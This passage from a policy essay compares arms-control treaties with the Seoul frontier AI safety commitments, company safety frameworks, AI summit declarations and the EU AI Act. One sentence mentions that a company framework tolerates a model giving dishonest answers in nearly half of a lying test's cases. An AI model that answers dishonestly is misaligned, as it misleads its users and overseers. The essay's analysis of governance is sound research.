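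China also has little to gain by joining, since it benefited from American and Russian limits without accepting any of its own. Members of a trade agreement can charge outsiders higher tariffs, but the United States and Russia could not disarm without making China safer. They could withhold that benefit only by ceasing to disarm, which hurts them as well. One absent rival can therefore undo a bargain between two others. China's growth was also one of the American complaints about the INF Treaty, which the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

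### Why lower limits need better inspection

The clearest historical case of cheating is the naval treaty that five powers signed in Washington in 1922. Downs and his co-authors report that scholars consider it both the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. The treaty let members convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers came closer to 36,000. An Italian cruiser and a Japanese one each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent, which the vagueness of some of the treaty's terms does not explain.

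Better inspection might have exposed more of Japan's violations, since the United States missed most of them. But the United States also did little about the ones it knew of, partly because of domestic politics. Downs and his co-authors cite Fred Iklé's point that detection matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. Even when inspectors find cheating, the rival government has to be willing to spend money or take risks to respond.

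Chayes (2006), one of the two lawyers behind the managerial view of compliance, identifies reassurance and deterrence as the main functions of verification. Both become harder as limits fall. Consider a state whose inspectors could miss up to 100 hidden warheads:

| Limit on each side | What 100 hidden warheads add to a cheat's arsenal |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,550 | 6.5% |
| 300 | 33% |
| 50 | 200% |

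If inspectors might miss *h* warheads, and governments will tolerate a secret advantage of at most a fraction *s* of the agreed limit, the lowest limit they can safely accept is *h*/*s*. With *h* at 100 and *s* at 10 percent, that is 1,000 warheads. To lower the limit to 100 with the same tolerance, they would need inspectors who could miss at most ten. Governments that are less afraid of one another can accept a higher *s*, and a state with submarines that can survive any attack may not care much about an extra hundred warheads. But the risk of missed warheads still restricts how deep the cuts can go. Trade negotiators seldom face this restriction, because exporters find out about a higher tariff when they have to pay it.

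Secret weapons also leave less time for a response. The threat to punish cheating later works only when the initial loss is small. If cheating could decide a war, the victim may have no later chance to punish it, so states will insist on more certainty before they sign. A lack of money or staff, which Chayes and Chayes thought explained many broken promises, is a weaker excuse for breaking arms control agreements. As they noted in *International Law and International Relations*, only states test nuclear weapons, so a state that has promised not to test can comply by controlling its own actions.

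### Non-proliferation after Iraq

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, allowed the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them but required them to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any. About 190 states belong today, though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

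Members without nuclear weapons have to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) apply safeguards, which are accounts and inspections meant to show that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. The comprehensive agreements that the agency introduced in the early 1970s applied safeguards to all of a country's nuclear material, but in practice inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. The agency aimed to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount it thought a country would need for a first bomb.

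After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings they did not inspect. Iraq's record on declared material had looked good, so a measure of compliance based on those inspections would have been badly misleading.

The International Atomic Energy Agency first made more use of powers it already had, such as asking for earlier information about new facilities. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors information about everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, access to more places at short notice, and the right to take environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared work through traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have put the protocol into force.

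The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best example in arms control of a broad agreement that became deeper. Each state could accept the Additional Protocol on inspections separately, so the members did not have to amend the treaty, which would have been very difficult. But this also allowed the states of most concern to refuse. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2006 and again in 2021. Brazil and Egypt have long declined to accept it. Some governments object to taking on further duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons, so the treaty's original division between nuclear and non-nuclear members now makes it harder to strengthen.

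The treaty's own effect on the spread of nuclear weapons is uncertain. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and there are nine today. But many countries that could have built a bomb had American protection, and others may never have wanted one. Downs and his co-authors thought in 1996 that the arrangement was already weakening because nuclear weapons had become relatively cheaper. Since then India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested weapons, but no country has done so while clearly a member.

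### Nuclear testing

In the early 1960s American, Soviet and British negotiators wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. Inspections mattered because underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The United States asked for about seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect without entering each other's territory, but not underground.

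More than 100 states signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty within months. France and China did not, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. Members with nuclear weapons moved their tests underground, and most of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests took place after 1963. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, so it had depth as an environmental agreement, but it did much less to slow the arms race.

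The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty took effect only in December 1990, after they had negotiated better ways to measure each other's explosions. Poor relations and a dispute about verification had delayed it.

Governments completed a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in 1996. India blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority could adopt it. But the treaty can take effect only after 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nearly 180 states have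 ratified the treaty, but any one of these nine states can keep it from taking effect.

The condition resembles the Montreal Protocol's requirement that members account for most consumption, but it allows no holdouts. Its drafters did not want states to give up testing while a rival could continue. India objected from the start, partly because the condition named India without its consent.

Even so, the ban has probably changed behaviour without being in force. Its monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's tests, and no other country is known to have conducted a nuclear explosion since 1998. States may have stopped mainly because they no longer needed full explosions to maintain their weapons, but a country that resumed testing would also face heavy criticism. This restraint now looks less secure. In October 2025 Trump ordered American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries,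 according to Gulf News' *Trump hails lowered 10% tariff, rare earth deal with Xi*. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions, which the United States last conducted in 1992. In February 2026 an American diplomat accused China of secret tests. Very small explosions remain hard to detect, which limits how reliable a ban on all explosions can be.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly 190 states now belong. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so the convention mostly confirmed a decision it had already made.

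The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, did not admit until 1992 that the programme had existed. The convention's members agreed in 1986 to exchange information about laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many never did so regularly.

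From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons and a small laboratory can destroy the evidence quickly. It also feared that inspectors would learn commercial secrets and details of its biological defence work. That December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their conference.

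People still disagree about whether the protocol would have worked. Its supporters claimed that it would make cheating riskier and suspicions easier to resolve, not that it would find every violation. The American objection was partly technical and sounder than is sometimes suggested. But the United States offered no other binding way to check compliance, and members have had none since.

The Biological Weapons Convention has widened considerably in more than fifty years but hardly deepened, and a working group created in 2022 is trying again to strengthen it. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the group's ninth session, in August 2026, after which only five days of negotiation remained to finish a report for a conference in 2027. Verification is one of the group's seven subjects. Delegates made progress on a mechanism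 for reviewing new science, including how often it would report, but remained divided over controls on transfers. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful uses, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports.

### Missile exports

Seven rich democracies created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. They agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon, with a strong presumption against selling any that could carry 500 kilograms more than 300 kilometres. There is no treaty, and each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences. In 1993 the members extended the guidelines to missiles for chemical and biological weapons, partly in response to the Gulf War. India's entry in 2016 brought the membership to 35.

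An agreement to restrict missile exports can start with a few members because suppliers can limit the spread of missiles somewhat without the buyers' consent. The Missile Technology Control Regime is often credited with helping to stop the Condor missile, a project that involved Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. But the regime's power depends on its members controlling most of the supply. North Korea sold missiles to several countries that members would not supply, and China has never been admitted, although it promised to follow the regime's guidelines.

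In 2002, members of the group helped launch the Hague Code of Conduct, which asks states to show restraint in developing ballistic missiles, report on their programmes and announce launches in advance. It started with 93 states and now has about 145, but China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined. The code is not legally binding, does not restrict exports and does not cover cruise missiles. The group's members kept their stricter rules for themselves and offered everyone else weaker ones, instead of widening the group into a universal agreement. This is close to what people who believe in a trade-off between breadth and depth would expect.

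### Do shocks and better verification produce deepening?

Iraq's secret programme led to stronger inspections within six years, after two decades of little change. Cases like this make it tempting to say that arms agreements deepen because of shocks rather than the passage of time. Looking at shocks that led nowhere makes the explanation less convincing:

| Shock | What followed |
|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | The hot line and the partial test ban, 1963 |
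| India's first nuclear test, 1974 | Seven suppliers began to write common rules for nuclear exports |
| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | An exchange of information, agreed in 1986 |
| Discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, 1991 | The Additional Protocol, 1997 |
| Yeltsin's admission about biological weapons, 1992 | Talks on a protocol, which collapsed in 2001 |
| Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests, 1998 | The US Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban, 1999 |
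| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | The United States tried to end the biological talks weeks later |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Russia suspended New START, 2023 |

Shocks preceded failures as well as most of the successes. There has been a crisis in nearly every decade since 1945, so almost any treaty would follow one within a few years. The case for a causal link is strongest for Iraq, because the new inspection powers addressed the exact weakness that the discovery there had exposed.

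Verification explains some of the difference. States could detect atmospheric tests from a distance in 1963, and IAEA inspectors could use environmental sampling in the 1990s. Nobody had an equally convincing method for verifying a ban on biological weapons. Export rules needed no inspection of rivals, because each supplier controlled its own sales. But good monitoring has not brought the comprehensive test ban into force, and inspectors left Russian missile bases in 2020 even though their methods still worked.

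Better verification can also result from political change rather than independently causing agreements to deepen. Inspectors could have counted warheads at Soviet bases in 1972 if Soviet leaders had let them in. By 1987 Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, so he accepted inspections that his predecessors had treated as spying. The same political change made deep cuts attractive and allowed them to be checked, so researchers cannot attribute all of the later depth to inspections.

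Institutions also mattered. The IAEA already had a staff, a budget and a board that could approve stronger safeguards without amending the treaty, so its officials could start work on a remedy as soon as Iraq's deception was discovered. Because the biological convention had no comparable organisation and its members took decisions by consensus, governments that worried about biological weapons first had to agree to hold negotiations.

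Time alone has done little to deepen arms control agreements or protect them. START came nineteen years after SALT I, and the Additional Protocol came twenty-seven years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no way to check compliance after more than fifty years. New START had an experienced staff and years of successful inspections, but these did not protect it once Russia and the United States were on opposite sides of a war.

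## Did the Seoul commitments deepen as the list of signatories grew?

Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the Seoul commitments started broad and weak and have no inspectors. But companies made them rather than governments, and each company writes its own rules. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four more in February 2025. Most have published a safety framework, but several of the leading companies have also weakened their most demanding promise, to stop work on a model they cannot make safe.

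### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains eight promises. Each company would assess the severe risks of its most advanced models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds beyond which it considered a risk intolerable, and say how it would keep its models below them. It would publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

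This last promise is less strict than it sounds, because each company sets its own thresholds. It is supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but nobody outside the company has to approve the thresholds. A company can therefore keep the promise by choosing a threshold that none of its models will reach, just as a country can comply with a cap on a tariff it never meant to raise.

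The promises on outside scrutiny are looser still. Companies agreed to consider the results of independent tests as appropriate, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* notes that companies can also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets, although they should share more with governments. The promises about models apply only to "frontier" models, those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company a year behind its rivals can argue that most of the text does not concern it yet.

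There is no penalty for breaking the commitments, and no organisation decides whether a company has broken them. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and a spokesperson answered that the agreements "speak for themselves". There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep voluntary commitments. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park six months earlier, four developers had agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly cites a report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet let the institute do this.

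### From sixteen companies to twenty

The UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), emphasised their geographic spread. The first sixteen companies to sign included one from China, two from the United Arab Emirates and nearly all the leading American developers.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI to the list of signatories. MLex (2025) noted that this raised the number of Chinese companies from one to three. Nvidia mainly designs chips, and Magic is a Californian start-up that works on automating research and programming. These additions lengthened the list by a quarter but increased the signatories' combined share of frontier AI development by much less.

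The UK government has not changed the list since, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). No signatory has formally left, and two of the most important Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not signed by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has a panel of outside experts grade nine leading companies.

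METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, keeps track of which companies have published frameworks. Its latest full count, from December 2025, gives this picture:

| Record | Signed in May 2024 | Signed in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| Published one later | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
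| Published a related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Twelve of the twenty had therefore published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* does not count IBM's document, which summarises existing practices without a plan for severe risks, or Samsung's, which is about AI that runs on devices such as phones. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no public framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

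Late signatories have been slightly less likely than the original ones to publish a framework (two of four, compared with ten of sixteen), but the numbers are too small to mean much. The gap between American companies and the rest is larger, with nine of the eleven American companies having published one, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had done so.

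### How much of this would have happened anyway?

The Seoul commitments cannot have caused three of the companies to write frameworks, because they already had them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024, just before the summit. In the government's press release, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs welcomed the commitments as a way to spread practices like the framework her company had already adopted. The commitments may still have made it more embarrassing for these companies to abandon their frameworks.

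The other nine are better evidence for an effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) could compare only three frameworks in August 2024, but METR (2025) had twelve by March 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February and Microsoft on 8 February, two days before the Paris summit opened. METR still had twelve in December 2025, so no other signatory had published a framework in the nine months after March.

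This pattern is hard to explain unless the deadline mattered. If companies had mainly been responding to the growing power of their models, or to laws they expected, the frameworks should have kept coming as the models improved. The commitments probably got several frameworks written sooner, though some companies may only have brought forward a document they would have published later in 2025. The pressure to publish also seems to have largely disappeared once the deadline passed.

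There is little evidence that signing changed the companies that ignored the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's grade for safety frameworks was a D minus for both Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not, both got an F. These are only four companies, and the institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings mostly to Chinese regulation. Still, if signing had made much difference by itself, Mistral and Z.ai should have scored differently from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

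### What is in the frameworks

A published framework can be nearly empty, so the count of twelve is a poor measure of depth even on paper. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the original signatories soon after the Paris deadline and found that most had not fully kept the promise. Its examples included Meta, which had published a framework.

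For METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), researchers compared all twelve frameworks and recorded which elements each contained. Separating the three companies that had frameworks before Seoul from the nine that came later gives these figures:

| Element of the framework | First three companies | Nine later companies |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels that trigger new safeguards | 3 | 6 |
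| Conditions for not deploying a model | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 3 | 5 |
| Testing meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 3 | 4 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 3 | 8 |
| Some form of oversight | 3 | 9 |

Companies that signed later promised less on average than the earlier signatories. Nearly all of them included security and oversight, which companies want for ordinary business reasons, but they more often left out the parts that could delay a product.

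The central Seoul promises are to set thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeds them. By METR's classification, only six of the twenty signatories had a framework with thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Three of the six had their frameworks before Seoul, so the commitments can have led at most three companies to adopt all of these elements, though other companies adopted some of them.

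METR's classification is also fairly generous, because it records whether a framework covers a subject and not how strictly. It credits both Microsoft and Google DeepMind with stopping conditions. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Google DeepMind lists examples of when it would consider a risk acceptable, including when its security matches that of other companies with similar models. Naver's framework says there may "in theory" be cases in which a system should not be deployed. Cohere's mostly covers malware, child exploitation material and discrimination, serious harms but not the catastrophes the Seoul text was mainly about.

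A precise threshold can be weak too. xAI's framework sets one that is easier to check than most, but it lets the company deploy a model that gives dishonest answers in just under half of the cases on a standard test of lying.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure strictness more fully in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, mostly because the frameworks used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits.

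Low scores are not surprising, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their standards. The scoring also involves a good deal of judgement. Comparing the companies with one another is more useful. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Companies seem to have borrowed the general format of one another's frameworks much more readily than the demanding parts.

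### Stronger documents with weaker promises to stop

The leading companies have rewritten their frameworks several times since Seoul, and the newer versions are usually longer and cover more risks. Google DeepMind's framework now also covers harmful manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and the risks of using a model inside the company before releasing it. Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 Meta published a new one that also covers loss of control over AI systems. For some cyber risks, the new framework uses test scores to decide when a model needs closer examination.

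Outside scrutiny has improved at Anthropic. In August 2024, all three frameworks METR studied included an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. Anthropic now promises to commission an outside review about once a year, though the reviewers will check only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. The Future of Life Institute found no provision for audits in the current frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework also named the internal councils that would approve its plans, while the current one refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

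According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous levels, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's change is the most striking because its framework had been the oldest and, by Stelling and colleagues' scoring, the strongest. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic would pause training if a model became too capable for the company's existing security, and would not resume until it had improved that security. If it could not reduce the risk of a deployed model, it would replace the model with a less capable one.

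On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, according to a copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. The Future of Life Institute calls it a "walk-back" on the pause commitments. The institute examined version 3.2, from April 2026, which separates the safeguards Anthropic will adopt itself from a more ambitious standard it recommends to the industry. When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with a model, it may now also consider how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors'. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide, but the company's board and a separate trust must approve if that comparison plays a major role.

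That extra approval is a safeguard, and Anthropic also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks the company is taking, even though the new policy may do less to prevent it from taking them. The policy is also still changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

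It is debatable whether any of this breaks the Seoul commitments. The companies said that their approaches might evolve, and promised only to explain any changes publicly. The text therefore allows a company to move its own threshold if it decides that a risk is tolerable after all. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, so those companies may have broken even the promise to explain.

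There is less evidence about depth in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks as largely built on "if-then commitments", under which a company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered their early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds have started to affect decisions about real products. In 2026 companies also judged some models too capable to release without tight restrictions. The Future of Life Institute mentions one example, Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

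A company might restrict such a model without any framework, because a disaster caused by its product would ruin its reputation and might bring lawsuits. To separate the framework's effect from self-interest, researchers would need a case in which a company held back a model whose release would have endangered others but not the company itself, along with internal records explaining why. The companies have published little such evidence. By its own account, Anthropic has put most of its framework into effect.

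### Why newcomers did not loosen the rules

The breadth-depth trade-off does not fit the Seoul commitments, because the companies have no common standard that reluctant newcomers could weaken. Anthropic's thresholds did not change when Cohere published a framework with few commitments on catastrophic risk. Gilligan would expect this when members can take on different obligations.

The average framework became weaker as more companies published one, because the newcomers promised less. Judged by its average, the agreement seemed to lose depth between 2024 and 2025, although the first three companies had not given up anything to admit the others. The WTO's average effect on trade could have fallen for the same reason.

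The pause pledges did weaken at the founding companies, but competition explains this better than the growth in membership does. To see how a rule that depends on competitors can loosen, suppose a company will not release a model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by more than one percentage point. The chance is now 1 percent, and its new model would raise it to 5 percent, so the company holds the model back.

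Then a rival releases a similar model with no safeguards, and the chance rises to 5 percent anyway. Releasing the first company's model would now raise it only to 5.5 percent, so the company's rule lets it go ahead, even though the world is more dangerous than when the rule stopped it. If the company had instead promised never to release a dangerous model while the total risk was above 2 percent, the rival's release would not have changed what it was allowed to do.

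Companies have a reasonable defence of such rules. If a dangerous capability is already available to everyone, a company that holds it back loses income and influence without making anyone much safer. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards in response to other companies, but only if it says so publicly, the change does not increase the overall risk, and its safeguards remain stronger than the others'. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risks against one another, they could all lower their standards.

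In the example, it makes no difference whether the rival signed the Seoul commitments. A stricter pact among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2024 would have faced the same pressure from Meta, xAI and DeepSeek either way. It would have needed a way to penalise outsiders or stay ahead of them, which three companies could hardly have managed without governments.

Downs's argument about enforcement fits the record better. A company has little reason to break a promise to publish a document or protect its models from thieves. It is more tempted to break a promise to halt a valuable model while rivals continue, and the Seoul commitments do nothing to offset that temptation. Twelve companies kept the easy promise, at least in form, but four of the leading companies loosened the promise to halt before most of them had been publicly tested on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they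 would support a pause in frontier development, but only if the other major companies, including Chinese ones, verifiably stopped at the same time.

### Why the shared text has stayed the same

The Seoul signatories have no vote on the text, so the founders could not have used gradual admission to protect a strict standard. Companies also face no entry test. MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the deadline for publishing a framework, missed it, and stayed on the list.

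The two governments could have required a framework before listing a company. If they had accepted any framework, the list would have started with three companies and reached twelve by March 2025. If they had insisted on thresholds and both stopping conditions, the list would have had six companies in December 2025, going by METR's data. Some companies might have written a better framework to get listed, and others would probably not have bothered. The governments listed companies in return for a promise, although a place on the list was one of the few benefits they could have withheld.

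Supporters of starting broad would look for a process that strengthens the text later. The Seoul text has no equivalent of the climate pledges that countries renew every five years. Its only deadline was the AI summit in Paris. Companies may strengthen or weaken their approach as long as they explain why.

The summits could have served as reviews. Governments held one in Paris in February 2025, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gave February 2026 as the date for the next, in India. But the British government has recorded only one change to the commitments, the addition of four names. The shared promises are as deep on paper as they were in May 2024, and any deepening has had to come from individual companies.

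The governments may have had to accept these gaps to get sixteen companies to sign within six months of the first summit. If they had asked for votes, audits or penalties, some companies might have refused, and the Chinese and Emirati ones would have been among the most likely to refuse. But those companies have mostly not followed through, so it is not clear that their signatures achieved much.

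### A template for other companies and for law

On a more favourable reading, the companies were never going to deepen the commitments themselves. Before Seoul, three companies had written frameworks, each in its own way. The commitments gave the others an outline and a deadline. They also gave critics specific promises to check, so the Midas Project could name the companies that had fallen short. Stelling and colleagues could compare twelve frameworks because they covered roughly the same ground. Ben Garfinkel, the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had predicted in the government's press release that the commitments would help the public judge individual companies.

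Some supporters said from the start that the promises should lead to regulation. In the same press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought that agreement on basic standards would help lay the foundation for national laws. This has partly happened. The European Union and California now have rules that refer to company frameworks, so a signatory that published nothing after Seoul may have to write a framework for a regulator.

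The Seoul outline also seems to have influenced companies that never signed it. DeepSeek and Alibaba have joined a separate set of Chinese commitments, and an earlier edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* links to an article on how closely those commitments mirror the Seoul ones. If the Chinese companies copied the Seoul text, counting its signatories understates its influence. But they have not published frameworks under the Chinese commitments either.

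Legislators could have got the idea for the laws without Seoul. METR says it introduced the concept of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had put it into practice before the summit, so legislators could have copied those three directly. The Seoul commitments probably helped by showing that companies in several countries would accept the idea, which makes it harder for any of them to tell a legislature that a framework is impossible to write.

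Using the companies' own frameworks in law also risks weakening those frameworks. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it is not yet clear what would count as a violation. The promises never had this force at Seoul, but the prospect of a fine gives each company's lawyers a reason to promise less in the next version.

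## Where has deeper cooperation on AI come from since Seoul?

Governments signed their own declarations at each of the AI summits, and these have gained signatories much faster than the companies' commitments have, but they have not become stricter. Most of the stricter obligations since 2024 come from individual legislatures and small groups of companies, and hardly any are promises from one country to another.

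### More signatures and fewer duties

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to study the risks together and write their own policies. The text did not oblige them to do anything specific.

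A smaller group met during the same summit to discuss testing new models. According to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), the group was made up of ten countries, the EU and the main Western AI companies, but not China. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024 and said in it that they wanted to build a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The network opened that November with Kenya as an extra member, and its institutes have since run joint tests. So the wide summits had a smaller group within them from the start, and that group did much of the practical work.

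The closest thing to a plan for deeper cooperation came at Seoul, where ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify the thresholds at which AI risks become severe and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). China signed neither of the Seoul texts. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no agreed thresholds. Its statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI. ThePrint counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

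Both were back a year later in New Delhi. By the end of that summit, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed its declaration, and three more countries joined within days, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration has seven themes, such as energy efficiency and access to computing, each with a voluntary initiative, and does not contain the word "risk", according to the text in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Companies made voluntary commitments in New Delhi too, but one of these concerned evidence about AI use and jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026).

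| Declaration | Endorsed by | Leading AI powers that stayed out | Most specific plan on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Shared research and separate national policies |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China | A network of safety institutes |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Proposals for risk thresholds before Paris |
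| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, Britain | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | None | None |

The number of signatories more than tripled while the plans for severe risks disappeared. Changes of government in Washington and London, and hosts with other priorities, probably explain more of this drift than a trade-off between breadth and depth does. The plans disappeared at Paris, where the United States, which has most of the leading developers, did not sign. By share of frontier AI, the Paris statement was therefore narrower than Bletchley's. Britain did not sign either, but its objection was different. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, whereas the British government thought the statement was too weak on national security.

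Supporters of starting broad can still point to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that began at Bletchley, because joint research also came before limits on acid rain. The New Delhi text might also keep poorer countries interested, which could matter if anyone later asks them to accept stricter rules. But none of the declarations requires members to report on their actions or sets a date for reconsidering their duties.

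### Laws that companies cannot decline

The strictest rules now in force are in the EU's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

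A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to a framework much like those that companies promised at Seoul, and normally to outside evaluation of the riskiest models. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act if they offer a covered model in the EU, and must show in another way that they comply.

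This removes much of the selection that makes voluntary agreements hard to judge. Mistral could, without penalty, ignore its Seoul promise to publish a framework, whereas a developer that dislikes the Act can escape it only by leaving the market. For example, Meta has withheld some of its models from European users. It is unknown whether the Act has made models safer, since the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

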